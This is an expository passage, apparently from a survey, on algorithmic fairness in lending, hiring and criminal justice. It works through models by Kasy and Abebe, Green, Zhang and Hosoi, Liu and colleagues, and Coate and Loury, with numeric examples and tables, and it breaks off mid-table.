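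In one of their examples, ending affirmative action makes hiring "fairer" and incomes less equal. Put in terms of 400 people, the example has two groups of 200, and half of each group is qualified. Members of group a have an income of 1, members of the disadvantaged group b have 0, and a job adds 1. With a subsidy for hiring from group b, an employer hires everyone in group b and the qualified half of group a. Average incomes are then 1.5 in group a and 1 in group b. Without the subsidy, the employer hires only the qualified half of each group. Precision in group b rises from 50% to 100%, matching group a's, but average income in group b falls to 0.5, so the income gap doubles.

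Kasy and Abebe then looked for the same tension in the COMPAS data. They estimated how risk scores affect time in jail and compared three scenarios. The first lowered each Black defendant's score by one point and raised each white defendant's by one. The second used the actual scores. The third gave the maximum score of 10 to every defendant who later reoffended and a score of 1 to everyone else.

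| Scenario | Share who reoffended among those scored above 4 (Black, white) | Estimated days in jail (Black, white) | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted scores | 67%, 55% | 49.1, 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Actual scores | 64%, 60% | 53.0, 29.5 | 23.5 |
| Perfect prediction | 100%, 100% | 65.9, 42.9 | 23.0 |

Moving from adjusted to actual scores brings precision closer to equality but nearly doubles the racial gap in jail time. Moving from actual scores to perfect prediction makes precision exactly equal and barely changes the gap, but it makes jail time far more unequal among defendants as a whole, with the interquartile range growing from 25 to 60 days. These estimates of what would have happened assume that defendants with the same recorded features but different scores are otherwise comparable, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption.

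Kasy and Abebe also propose measuring whose interests a decision rule serves by working out how much weight each person's welfare would need for the rule to be the best choice. Suppose approving an applicant costs $100, and approval would be worth $200 to one applicant and $1,000 to another. Approving only the first makes sense only if a dollar to the first applicant has a weight above 100/200 = 0.5 and a dollar to the second has a weight below 100/1,000 = 0.1. The rule therefore values a dollar to the first applicant more than five times as much as a dollar to the second. Kasy and Abebe treat these implied weights as one measure of social power. A rule that maximises profit can imply weights that a bank's shareholders would probably not defend openly.

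### Ideal standards in a non-ideal world

In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), the philosopher Sina Fazelpour and the computer scientist Zachary Lipton trace these problems to a method that many fairness researchers share. Political philosophers who work in ideal theory describe a perfectly just society and judge the real one by how far it falls short. Those who work in non-ideal theory start with an actual injustice and ask what causes it, what would reduce it and who should act. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that most work on fairness metrics is ideal theory on a small scale. A researcher imagines a fair world, writes down an equality that would hold there, and adjusts an algorithm until the equality holds in the real one.

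The same departure from the ideal can have different causes. In US higher education, white students are underrepresented relative to Asian students, and Black students are underrepresented relative to white students. Both gaps violate demographic parity, but only the second results from a long history of discrimination against the underrepresented group, so a rule that treats the two alike ignores an important difference. Some injustices also involve no comparison. A judge who denies parole to every prisoner without reading the files treats all groups equally but still wrongs many of the prisoners.

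Enforcing equality between groups can also hurt the people it is meant to help. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an earlier study, co-written by Lipton, of graduate admissions in computer science. The algorithms had to admit men and women at equal rates without using gender as an input. They did so by favouring applicants in subfields that women chose more often, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated subfields such as machine learning. Women who applied to work on machine learning, where women were scarcest, lost out because their applications resembled men's.

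Non-ideal theorists treat an ideal such as colour-blindness as a hypothesis about what might fix a problem, and revise it if it does not. On this view, whether an employer that ignores race will reduce racial inequality is partly an empirical question, and the answer can differ between places and decades. Non-ideal theory is harder to apply than a fairness metric because it requires a causal account of the injustice, and experts often disagree about causes.

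Fazelpour and Lipton take the incompatibility theorem to show that a single decision-maker cannot remove every disparity in an unequal society by changing predictions alone. The data also contain people's features, groups and outcomes, which the decision-maker does not control.

### Changing the stakes as well as the rule

If the conflict between metrics comes from conditions outside the decision, one response is to change those conditions. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) argues for this response, using the distinction between formal and substantive equality from legal and political theory. Formal equality means judging everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision, while substantive equality means removing the social hierarchies that put some groups below others. Green argues that fixed metrics treat fairness as formal equality, and that even a perfectly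 accurate risk score would lead courts to jail Black defendants at a higher rate where past and present discrimination has given them a higher rate of reoffending.

Green proposes two kinds of intervention that change structural conditions instead of the decision rule. The relational response reduces the differences that people bring to the decision, and the structural response reduces the harm that a bad result does to them. In US college admissions, a relational response would be better schooling for Black children, so that fewer are behind when they apply. A structural response would be more ways to live comfortably without a degree. Affirmative action does neither, because it redistributes places but leaves the competition for them as unequal and as important as before.

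For defendants awaiting trial, the first response includes housing, education and welfare policies that reduce crime. The second includes jailing fewer people and offering support to those at high risk. Green reports that several US jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Detention can itself make later crime more likely, so the trade-off between equality and public safety may be smaller than it appears in a model with only two options, release and detain.

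Green's method has three steps:

1. Ask whether the disparity in the data reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse.
2. If either is true, look for reforms before or after the decision.
3. Only then ask whether an algorithm could help with those reforms.

If the answer to both questions in the first step is no, Green accepts that the usual metrics are appropriate. An algorithm can also help with reform without predicting anyone's risk. For example, several states use software to clear old criminal records faster.

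"Escaping" the theorem is a strong way to put this. Schooling and housing reforms could in time equalise base rates, and the metrics would then no longer have to conflict. Reducing the penalty does not remove the conflict but makes it matter less, as when people with high risk scores receive services instead of jail.

### A mortgage model

Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, put Green's second response into a mathematical model, building on earlier lending models, including one by Liu and co-authors. Each applicant has a chance π of paying on time. A bank approves everyone whose π is at least β, using the same threshold for both groups, as US law against disparate treatment suggests it must. After one round, an applicant's chance becomes:

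- π + k, if the bank approves the loan and the borrower pays on time
- π − ck, if the bank approves the loan and the borrower pays late
- π, if the bank refuses

The result cannot go below 0 or above 1. The number k is the benefit of paying on time, which builds credit and wealth, and c is the size of the penalty for paying late relative to that benefit. An approved applicant gains k with probability π and loses ck with probability 1 − π, so the expected change is

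πk − (1 − π)ck = k((1 + c)π − c)

This is positive when π is above c/(1 + c). With c = 1, a loan helps anyone with more than a 50% chance of paying on time. With c = 4, it helps only those above 80%.

Suppose c = 1 and the bank approves two applicants, one from the better-off group with a chance of 0.8 and one from the disadvantaged group with a chance of 0.6. Their chances rise by 0.6k and 0.2k on average, so the applicant who needed the loan less gains three times as much, and the gap between them grows by 0.4k. If c falls to zero for only the disadvantaged applicant, that applicant also gains 0.6k on average and the gap stays the same.

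The table shows the expected changes in percentage points for k = 0.05, so that paying on time adds five points.

| Policy | Applicant at 80% | Applicant at 60% | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve both | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Approve only the first | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve both, halve the penalty for both | +3.5 | +2 | +1.5 |
| Approve both, remove the penalty for the second | +3 | +3 | 0 |

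No threshold reduces this gap. The bank can stop it from growing by refusing both applicants, but this denies each of them a loan that would have helped.

Zhang and Hosoi prove a general version for whole groups. If the better-off group has at least as large a share of its members above every possible value of π (stochastic dominance), and nobody reaches 0 or 1 during the round, then that group's average chance rises by at least as much as the other group's. This is because, under the formula, at any threshold of c/(1 + c) or higher, the expected gain is zero for people the bank refuses and grows with π for those it approves.

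Their corollary extends this to every threshold, which is too broad, because the gap can shrink when the threshold is below c/(1 + c). With c = 1, suppose everyone in the better-off group has a 40% chance of paying on time, everyone in the other group has a 20% chance, and the bank sets its threshold at 30%. The other group gets no loans, and the gap narrows only because the better-off group gets loans that harm it, losing 0.2k on average. The accurate claim is that any common threshold that narrows the gap leaves the better-off group worse off than the best threshold would, with no gain to the disadvantaged group. The best threshold is the same for both groups because it depends on k and c, not on how many people in each group have a given chance of paying on time.

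People whom the bank refuses never change in this model, so anyone who falls below the threshold stays there. Anyone who reaches 100% never pays late again. Zhang and Hosoi prove that everyone eventually ends up in one of these two positions. If all members of both groups reach 100%, the gap closes by itself, so the result about widening gaps has to exclude people at the limits.

### Comparing three interventions

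The researchers compared changing only the threshold, reducing the penalty for everyone, and reducing it only for the disadvantaged group. They assumed that the resources needed to cut one group's penalty by a given percentage could cut everyone's by half that percentage. They scored each policy on the remaining gap, weighted by α, and the change in each group's average chance, weighted by 1 − α.

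In simulations with invented populations, a policymaker who cared mostly about total improvement (α = 0.2) often did best by helping only the disadvantaged group. A policymaker who cared mostly about equality (α = 0.8) more often did best by changing only the threshold. The example above helps explain this surprising result. Cutting the penalty helps people in proportion to how often they pay late. The applicant at 60% pays late twice as often as the one at 80%, so cutting the penalty helps that applicant twice as much. Removing the penalty for that applicant alone raises the two chances by six points in total, while halving it for both raises them by 5.5. A policymaker who cares only about the gap can close it by making the better-off group worse off. Philosophers call this levelling down, and Zhang and Hosoi regard it as a reason to change the penalty instead.

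The scoring formula, at least as printed, wrongly takes the absolute value of each group's change, so a loss would count in a policy's favour. The recommendations for changing the threshold are therefore less well supported than the theorem.

Zhang and Hosoi also ran the model on US mortgage data. Public records of 2021 applications in Massachusetts list applicants' race but not whether they later paid late. Data from Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages, include payment histories but not race. The researchers used 8,867 Fannie Mae loans from the state to fit a formula for late payment, with four features that both datasets share: loan amount, loan-to-value ratio, debt-to-income ratio and the number of units in the property. They then applied the formula to the 2021 applicants to estimate each person's chance of paying on time. White applicants' estimated chances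 were higher than Black applicants' throughout the range, so the dominance condition held.

They then simulated 20 rounds of lending. When c was below 1, both groups approached 100% and the choice of policy mattered little. When c was above 1, cutting the penalty for everyone worked best if a large reduction was possible. If only a small reduction was possible and the policymaker put equality first, changing the threshold worked best. In a separate run of 25 rounds with c = 2, average chances under the best threshold were about 94% for white applicants and 90% for Black applicants.

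These results do not measure the effect of a real policy. Zhang and Hosoi tried a range of penalties rather than estimating the actual one. In a simple linear version of their formula, the four features explained only about 2% of the variation in late payment, and the public application data omit credit scores, which would have helped. The simulated bank also reconsiders every household in every round, unlike real mortgage lenders. Zhang and Hosoi think the model may suit renters better, since a single missed payment can lead to an eviction filing and then to job loss or worse health.

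A larger omission is how borrowers and lenders would respond to a lower penalty for late payment. Some borrowers might pay late more often, and lenders might raise interest rates to cover the cost. The model includes neither effect, so it probably overstates the benefit of a lower penalty. The law that prevents a bank from setting thresholds by race would probably also prevent the group-specific version, which sets late fees by race, so a real programme might have to target low-income borrowers instead.

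### What can a lender or developer do?

A lender might reply that it did not create residential segregation and cannot fund schools, and that the developer of its credit model has even less power. Both can choose a fairness metric, so it seems reasonable to judge them on that choice.

Young accepts part of this. She separates liability, which assigns blame, from a "social connection" model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares responsibility for working to change it. The lender can have that responsibility without being guilty of anything. Young also draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's view that those who can do more have greater obligations.

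*Why the Social Connection Model Fails* disputes that merely taking part in a structure creates such a responsibility. It suggests that the intuition rests on other facts, such as whether someone perpetuates the injustice, benefits from it or can redress it. This would excuse many shoppers and junior programmers but fewer banks, since a bank that sets late fees and profits from them both benefits from the injustice and can redress it.

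The mortgage model helps show where that capacity lies. A lender can lower its own late fees and offer forbearance, which lets borrowers pause payments during a crisis. Zhang and Hosoi cite evidence that the borrowers who used such programmes early in the COVID-19 pandemic were largely minority and low-income, and that the programmes reduced inequality. But a late payment also lowers the credit score that every other lender sees, and changing that would require action by credit bureaus or regulators. The objection is therefore much stronger against demands that a lender fix schools or housing than against demands that it soften its own penalties.

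The objection overstates what Green asks of developers, which is to stop treating a mathematical test as enough to show that an algorithm promotes equality, to consider what happens to people after the decision, and to be willing not to build a system that would make inequality worse. Kasy and Abebe propose a more technical task, an audit that estimates how changing an algorithm would affect the distribution of income, jail time or another outcome that matters to the people concerned. The audit requires data in which similar people received different decisions for reasons unrelated to their prospects. A company can often produce such data with a randomised trial, but a court usually cannot.

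Fazelpour and Lipton leave open how responsibility should be divided. If sex affects schooling and schooling affects hiring, they see no simple way to say how much of the resulting gap an employer must correct, and they think statistics alone cannot settle it. They are more definite that employers and vendors should not make claims like that of the hiring platform Pymetrics, which described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on demographic parity alone. Narayanan (2025) goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, arguing that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous" relationship with what happens to people. Even a vendor with no power over schools or wages can avoid presenting a passed test as proof that its customers' hiring is just.

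## Can a fairness rule harm the group it is meant to protect?

A borrower who defaults has a lower credit score than before the loan. A fairness rule that makes a bank lend more to a disadvantaged group can therefore leave that group with worse credit. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) used a simple model to work out when this happens, and Zhang and Hosoi later built their mortgage model on it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the 2018 result as a case of performative prediction, in which predictions change the population they describe.

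### One round of lending

The model follows two groups through a single round of lending. Each person has a credit score x, and people with that score repay with probability p. As in the mortgage model, borrowers gain from repaying and lose from defaulting, and a refusal changes nothing. The average change in a group's score is

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the expected change in score for a borrower who starts at x.

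Liu and colleagues' simulations add 75 points for repayment and take away 150 for default, so the expected change is

Δ = 75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

This is positive when p is above 2/3. The bank has a break-even point of its own. If it earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default, a loss ratio of 4:1, it expects to make

100p − 400(1 − p) = 500p − 400

The bank's expected profit is positive only when p, the borrower's chance of repaying, is above 80%. On average, a loan to someone with a 70% chance of repaying raises the borrower's score but loses the bank money.

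Now imagine 1,000 applicants, 900 from group a and 100 from group b, the disadvantaged group.

| Chance of repaying | Share of group a | Share of group b | Bank's expected profit per loan | Borrower's expected score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 20% | +$50 | +52.5 |
| 70% | 10% | 30% | −$50 | +7.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | −$150 | −37.5 |

A bank that cares only about profit lends to everyone with a 90% chance of repaying and nobody else. Group b's average score rises by 0.2 × 52.5 = 10.5 points. If the bank also lent to the 30 members of group b with a 70% chance, the average would rise by 12.75 points in total. Any further loans would go to people with a 50% chance and would reduce that gain.

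Liu and colleagues call the graph of this relationship the outcome curve. It bends downwards because a bank that lends to more of a group has to go further down its list, where each new borrower is less likely to repay. For group b it passes through these points:

| Share of group b that gets a loan | Average score change | |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | |
| 20% | +10.5 | Profit maximisation |
| 50% | +12.75 | Best rate for the group |
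| 56% | +10.5 | Same result as profit maximisation |
| 84% | 0 | |
| 90% | −2.25 | Demographic parity |
| 100% | −6 | |

A policy causes active harm if the group's average score falls. It causes relative harm if the group does worse than it would under profit maximisation. Lending to 70% of group b, for example, would cause relative harm but no active harm, because the average score would rise by 5.25 points, compared with 10.5 under profit maximisation.

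### Why profit maximisation causes no active harm

Liu and colleagues assume that any loan with a positive expected profit also raises the borrower's expected score. They reason that a bank has to be more cautious than borrowers because it loses the money it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only interest when a borrower repays. Under this assumption, every loan a profit-maximising bank makes helps the borrower on average, so neither group's average score can fall.

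The assumption may not hold for very expensive loans. If a lender earned $100 on each repaid loan and lost $50 on each default, it would lend to anyone with more than a one-in-three chance of repaying. Everyone in group b would then get a loan, and the group would lose 6 points on average even without a fairness rule. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, cites evidence that profit-maximising loans can harm borrowers.

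Avoiding active harm is also a low standard. In the example, profit maximisation raises group a's average score by 47.25 points and group b's by 10.5, so the gap between them grows by almost 37 points in one round.

### How demographic parity can lend too much

Under demographic parity, the bank can choose the shared lending rate that earns it the most money. Between 50% and 90%, each extra percentage point adds nine loans to group a, which earn $450 in total, and one loan to group b, which loses $150. The bank therefore raises the rate to 90%, where group a runs out of profitable applicants.

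At that rate, the bank lends to 40 people in group b who have only a 50% chance of repaying. They lose 37.5 points each on average, which outweighs the gains of the rest of the group and lowers group b's average by 2.25 points. The bank's expected profit also falls, from $41,500 to $34,000.

This result depends on group b being small. If it made up 30% of the applicants, each extra percentage point above 50% would add seven loans to group a, earning $350, and three to group b, losing $450. The bank would stop at 50%, which happens to be the best rate for group b. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if lending to the disadvantaged group at the rate the other group gets under profit maximisation would lower the disadvantaged group's average score, then demographic parity causes active harm whenever that group is a small enough share of the population.

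### How equal opportunity can lend too little

In the example, equal opportunity, which equalises approval rates only among people who would repay, harms group b almost as much as parity does. The profit-maximising bank already approves 92% of group a's repayers, and to approve the same share of group b's repayers it has to lend to about 90% of the group. Group b's average score falls by about 2.2 points.

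Liu and colleagues describe a case in which the two groups' score distributions have the same shape, but the disadvantaged group's scores are all lower by the same amount. For some group sizes, demographic parity then lowers that group's average score, while equal opportunity raises it. The researchers also found cases in which parity helps the group and equal opportunity harms it, so neither rule is safer in general.

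Equal opportunity can also make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximised profit. This can happen when the chance of repaying varies widely within that group. In a changed version of the example, 40 of the 100 people in group b have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 60 have a 10% chance. In group a, half have a 90% chance and half have a 70% chance. A profit-maximising bank lends only to people with a 90% chance, who make up 40% of group b and 50% of group a. It reaches 86% of group b's expected repayers (36 of 42) but only 56% of group a's, because many people in group a with a 70% chance would have repaid.

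By the standard of equal opportunity, group b is now the favoured group. The bank could fix this by making hundreds of unprofitable loans to group a, but it is much cheaper to refuse applicants in group b who were likely to repay. The bank therefore cuts lending to group b from 40% to about 26%, and the group's average gain drops from 21 points to about 14, which is relative harm.

Requiring equal precision can have a similar effect. With one threshold for everyone, a disadvantaged group's approved applicants usually repay less often than the other group's. Baumann shows that a profit-maximising decision-maker who has to equalise these repayment rates may set a higher threshold for the disadvantaged group.

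### The simulation with real credit scores

Liu and colleagues applied the model to the 2003 US credit scores that Hardt and co-authors had used. They compared Black and white borrowers, who made up 18% and 82% of the simulated population. They took each group's repayment rates at each score from the data and kept the score changes of +75 and −150 points.

At a loss ratio of 4:1, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Profit maximisation and equal opportunity had similar effects to each other, and neither caused active harm. At a loss ratio of 10:1, none of the three policies caused active harm.

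Parity did less damage when defaults cost the bank more. A bank with a 10:1 ratio breaks even at a repayment chance of about 91%, so it refuses many white applicants whom it would have approved at 4:1. Parity ties the approval rate for Black applicants to this lower white rate, which keeps it below the level at which their average score would fall. Borrowers still gain on average above a 67% chance of repayment, so there are also many more people whom a loan would help but whom the bank would otherwise refuse, and a fairness rule does good by pushing it to approve some of them.

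The scores and repayment rates in this simulation are real, but the score changes are assumptions, and the bank is imaginary. The simulation shows that the harm could occur with a realistic distribution of scores. It is not evidence that any real lender's fairness rule has lowered anyone's credit.

### When the scores are wrong

The case for parity is stronger if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's chance of repaying. In the original example, suppose the people in group b whom the bank rates at 70% really have an 85% chance of repaying, and those it rates at 50% have a 70% chance. The bank acts on its ratings, so it makes the same decisions as before. Profit maximisation still raises group b's average by 10.5 points, but parity now raises it by almost 26 points instead of lowering it.

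Liu and colleagues prove that underestimating a group's scores makes the bank lend less to that group under both profit maximisation and parity, and also under equal opportunity if the errors meet a further condition. Lending more to the group is then more likely to help it. Someone who thinks credit scores are biased against a group can therefore accept the model and still support parity.

Scores that are too high cause the opposite problem. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) adds a credit bureau to the model that raises every score below 600 to 600. The change was meant to help low-scoring applicants regardless of group. But when the bank's threshold for the disadvantaged group was below 600, the group's average outcome got worse, because the bank lent to people who qualified with their raised scores but were unlikely to repay. Demographic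 parity led to more of these loans than equal opportunity did.

### Aiming at the outcome directly

A bank could aim to improve a group's credit directly instead of pursuing an equal rate. Liu and colleagues propose raising the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible without giving up more than a set amount of profit. The bank lends to applicants from that group, starting with the highest scores, until it reaches the top of the outcome curve or the limit on lost profit.

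In the example, a budget of $1,500 lets the bank reach the best rate, 50%, and group b gains 12.75 points. With only $500, the bank can approve ten more people than it would if it only maximized profit, and group b gains 11.25 points. Demographic parity costs the bank $7,500 and leaves group b worse off than before.

Rolf and colleagues extended this idea to cases where the bank has only rough predictions of both profit and welfare. Their rule approves a person when

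(1 − α) × profit + α × welfare gain ≥ 0

where α is the weight on welfare. Lending to someone in group b with a 70% chance of repaying costs the bank $50 and raises the borrower's score by 7.5 points on average, so it is worthwhile if a point is worth at least $6.67. No value of α can justify lending to someone with a 50% chance, because both the bank and the borrower expect to lose.

Rolf and colleagues also show that prediction errors reduce the weighted total by at most (1 − α) times the average error in predicted profit plus α times the average error in predicted welfare. They tested the approach on abalone fishing and on about 40,000 YouTube videos, where it could raise average quality substantially with almost no loss of engagement. They did not test it on loans, where welfare is harder to measure.

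This approach is a simple dynamic criterion, since it evaluates a rule by how the rule changes the group. But it ignores group a, and in the example the gap between the groups still grows by 34.5 points at the best rate for group b. It also requires an accurate forecast of how loans affect people. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank knows every repayment chance and every score change, whereas a real bank sees repayment only from people it approved.

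Creager and colleagues tested how much errors in estimated repayment chances matter by giving a simulated equal-opportunity lender estimates based on both groups together instead of each group separately. Over several rounds, the bank's profit hardly changed, but the forecasts of each group's scores were much less reliable. A bank's model could therefore predict profits well but mispredict whether its loans help the disadvantaged group.

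### If refusal also does damage

In the basic model, an applicant's score does not change when a lender refuses a loan. Liu and colleagues say that a refused application can lower a real credit score, but by much less than a default does. Creager and colleagues point out that going without a loan can cause other financial trouble. Someone who cannot borrow to repair a car may lose a job and then miss payments on existing debts.

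The ranking of the policies can reverse if refusal lowers an applicant's score. The table gives the average score change for group b in the original example if each refusal lowers the applicant's score by 0, 20 or 50 points.

| Cost of a refusal | Profit maximisation (20% approved) | Top half approved | Demographic parity (90% approved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | +10.5 | +12.75 | −2.25 |
| 20 points | −5.5 | +2.75 | −4.25 |
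| 50 points | −29.5 | −12.25 | −7.25 |

Once a refusal lowers a person's score by more than about 13 points, profit maximisation causes active harm. Above about 18 points, parity leaves group b better off than profit maximisation does. At 50 points, even a person with a 50% chance of repaying does better with a loan than without one, and parity is the best of the three policies.

Liu and colleagues allow for this possibility with a version of the formula that includes the effect of refusal. They say their results still hold as long as profit maximisation does not lower the group's average. The last two rows of the table do not meet that condition. The warning about parity is therefore strongest where refusal does little harm, as with a loan for a holiday, and much weaker where people badly need the money and cannot borrow elsewhere.

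### Is a higher score a better outcome?

The model also treats a group's average score as its welfare, which hides differences between individuals. Of the 40 people in group b who get risky loans under parity, about 20 repay and gain 75 points each, while the rest default and lose 150 each. Liu and colleagues leave effects on individuals for future work, but say that many of their results would hold for other measures of well-being.

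A credit score measures how safe it is to lend to a person, which is only part of that person's welfare. A loan that pays for an operation may be worth a damaged credit record. If borrowers valued a loan as much as 40 points on their score, parity would benefit group b in the original example, even if refusals did no harm. An unaffordable loan can also do harm that a credit score does not capture, such as stress or the loss of a home.

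*Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) separates people's measured welfare from their true welfare and considers a rule that equalises measured welfare between two groups. It proves that the rule leaves everyone in the disadvantaged group at least as well off as before if the same group is disadvantaged on both measures. Otherwise, the rule cannot help the group that is truly disadvantaged and may harm it. This guarantee is reassuring where approval always benefits people, but it cannot extend to loans that hurt the borrower on average.

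Fairness rules can also do harm even when approval always benefits the people who receive it. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) count a group as better off when more of its members get a favourable decision. They studied a common kind of classifier that divides applicants with a single boundary, and gradually tightened the limit on how much a fairness measure could differ between groups. They proved that a tighter limit can leave neither group with more approvals, and sometimes leaves both with fewer.

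Liu and colleagues also assume that the scores stay equally accurate whichever rule the bank follows. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites research from 2022 suggesting otherwise. In that research, rules requiring equal impact could make everyone worse off, including the protected group, because the rules gave firms less reason to invest in accurate models.

### When a fairer rule is better for the bank too

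A fairness rule normally costs a bank money on today's applicants. Using the same kind of lending model, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, study when a fairer rule would leave the bank better off once its decisions had changed the people who apply.

Their bank chooses a threshold for each group to minimise

(1 − λ) × bank's loss + λ × unfairness

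where λ is the weight on fairness. Each policy then changes applicants' scores, and the bank applies the same policy to the changed population. A weight is dominated if some higher weight does at least as well on both profit and fairness after those changes, and better on one of them. Choosing a dominated weight is a mistake for both sides.

The answer depends on how the bank measures unfairness. An egalitarian measure is the gap between the two groups' losses, such as their refusal rates. A Rawlsian measure, named after John Rawls, is the loss of whichever group is worse off. Under the egalitarian measure, the bank can close the gap by levelling down, that is, by refusing more people in the better-off group. Putting more weight on Rawlsian fairness never lowers either group's approval rate.

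Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, for the Rawlsian measure, every weight below some positive level is dominated if disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point would, on average, cost the bank less in future after being approved than after being refused.

We can see why from an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying, on whom the 4:1 bank expects no profit or loss today. If repaying would raise that chance to 85%, the bank could then expect to make $25 on the next loan. If the person defaults, the bank can refuse the next application and lose nothing more. Lending today is therefore worth 0.8 × $25 = $20 in future profit, while refusing is worth nothing. The same reasoning applies to people just below 80%, on whom the bank expects to lose very little today. When the bank counts only profits and losses on loans it makes, the condition holds whenever repayment improves a borrower's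 prospects.

The egalitarian measure also requires that the bank gain more from the disadvantaged group than it loses by refusing good applicants in the other group, and that the disadvantaged group not overtake the other after the scores change.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested this with the same 2003 credit data. They drew 500,000 simulated applicants, 12% of them Black and 88% white, and used a loss ratio of 5:1. Applicants lost 150 points for a default and 50 for a refusal. They then varied the reward for repayment under the Rawlsian measure.

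| Points gained by repaying | Weights on fairness that are dominated | Score required of Black applicants at the lowest weight that is not dominated |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below about 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | Below about 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | Below about 0.27 | About 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the bank required a score of about 655 from Black applicants. The more repayment improved people's scores, the further the bank could lower this threshold and still benefit. The threshold for white applicants did not change. With the egalitarian measure and a reward of 75 points, by contrast, the bank did best by ignoring fairness. As the weight on fairness approached 0.4, the bank raised the threshold for white applicants from around 600 to 700, and because they were the large majority, the lost business outweighed the gains.

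The comparison measures the bank's profit on the changed population but not its losses on the loans that changed it. Those losses are tiny just below the break-even point, but they could be substantial at a threshold of 580 instead of 655. To recoup them, a bank would also need to keep enough of the borrowers whose scores improved, and some would move to a competitor. The theorem gives a reason to lend a little more generously, but the thresholds in the table probably overstate how far a bank could lower its threshold without losing money overall.

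These results are compatible with Liu and colleagues' warning. The 5:1 bank breaks even when the chance of repayment is 83%, while a loan raises the borrower's expected score whenever that chance is above 67%. A small weight on fairness adds loans between those two points, and these help borrowers. Demographic parity can force the bank to lend to people whose chances of repayment are far below both. Generous lending also looks better here because being refused lowers a person's score. Someone who would lose 50 points from a refusal does better with a loan at any repayment chance above 44%.

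### When the decision-maker gains from people's decline

Valdrighi and colleagues show that a bank's gain does not mean its customers have gained. They change the bank's measure of success from profit to the number of mistakes it makes, including refusals of people who would have repaid.

A lender that refuses an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying has a 50% chance of being wrong. Suppose it instead approves the applicant, who defaults and whose chance of repaying then falls to 20%. The lender can refuse the next application with only a 20% chance of being wrong. Its accuracy has improved because the applicant has become less likely to repay.

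To isolate this effect, Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which defaulting lowered an applicant's credit score by 150 points, while repaying or being refused a loan left it unchanged. As the weight on fairness rose, the bank approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, and the group's average chance of repaying fell. The bank's accuracy improved, so larger weights on fairness were better than small ones on accuracy without being worse on fairness. The same decisions never increased the bank's profit.

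A fairness measure can improve because the group it is meant to protect has become worse off. Equal opportunity in lending counts only refusals of people who would have repaid. If being refused damages people's prospects more than defaulting does, many of those refused will no longer be able to repay by the next round. Refusing them again then doesn't count as wrongful, so a bank that refuses more people can appear to treat the group better.

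## What happens to group differences when decisions are repeated?

Banks and employers make the same kind of decision year after year, and each round affects who applies in the next. People also decide whether to train, study or save based partly on how they expect to be treated. A model of one round of lending therefore cannot show whether a gap between groups will eventually close. To find out, researchers look for a steady state, in which the population stops changing as long as the decision rule stays the same. Economists studying affirmative action used this approach long before machine learning researchers took up the question.

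### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, asked whether minority workers would keep their gains from affirmative action after the policy ended. In their model, employers fill a demanding job from two groups with the same range of training costs. Only trained workers can do the job. Employers cannot see who has trained, but they see each worker's group and a test score. A worker trains if

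c ≤ ω[F_u(s) − F_q(s)]

where c is the cost of training, ω is the value of the job to the worker, and s is the score the employer requires. F_u(s) and F_q(s) are the chances that an untrained and a trained worker score below s. The right-hand side is small if the standard is so low that nearly everyone gets the job, or so high that nearly nobody does.

In a simple version of the model, a test has three results: pass, fail and unclear. Suppose 40% of trained workers pass, 80% of untrained workers fail, and everyone else gets an unclear result. The job is worth $10,000 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly between zero and $10,000. An employer gains $4,500 from hiring a trained worker and loses $10,000 from hiring an untrained one.

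If employers believe that 80% of a group has trained, they hire people with unclear results because they expect 12 out of 13 of them to be trained. A trained worker is then certain to get the job, and an untrained one has a 20% chance. This makes training worth $8,000, so 80% of the group trains. If employers believe that only 40% has trained, they refuse people with unclear results because they expect a third of them to be untrained. Training then raises a worker's chance from zero to 40%. This makes it worth $4,000, so 40% of the group trains. Each belief turns out to be correct because employers act on it.

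Employers can hold the higher belief about group a and the lower one about group b. They then hire 84% of group a and 16% of group b, even though the groups started with identical prospects. An audit would show that the employers' estimates are calibrated in both groups. No single employer can change this pattern, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet.

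### When equal hiring rates end a stereotype

If the government requires demographic parity in hiring and group b makes up 5% of workers, the cheapest way for employers to comply is to keep hiring 84% of group a and raise group b's rate to match. Too few members of group b pass or get an unclear result to reach 84%, so employers also have to hire two-thirds of those who fail. As a result, an untrained worker in group b has a 73% chance of getting the job. This makes training worth only about $2,700, so only 27% of the next cohort trains. Employers then have to hire an even larger share of those who fail, which further weakens the incentive to train.

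The table compares this case with one in which the job is worth only $6,000 to workers.

| Share of group b that trains | Job worth $10,000 | Job worth $6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 40% | 24% |
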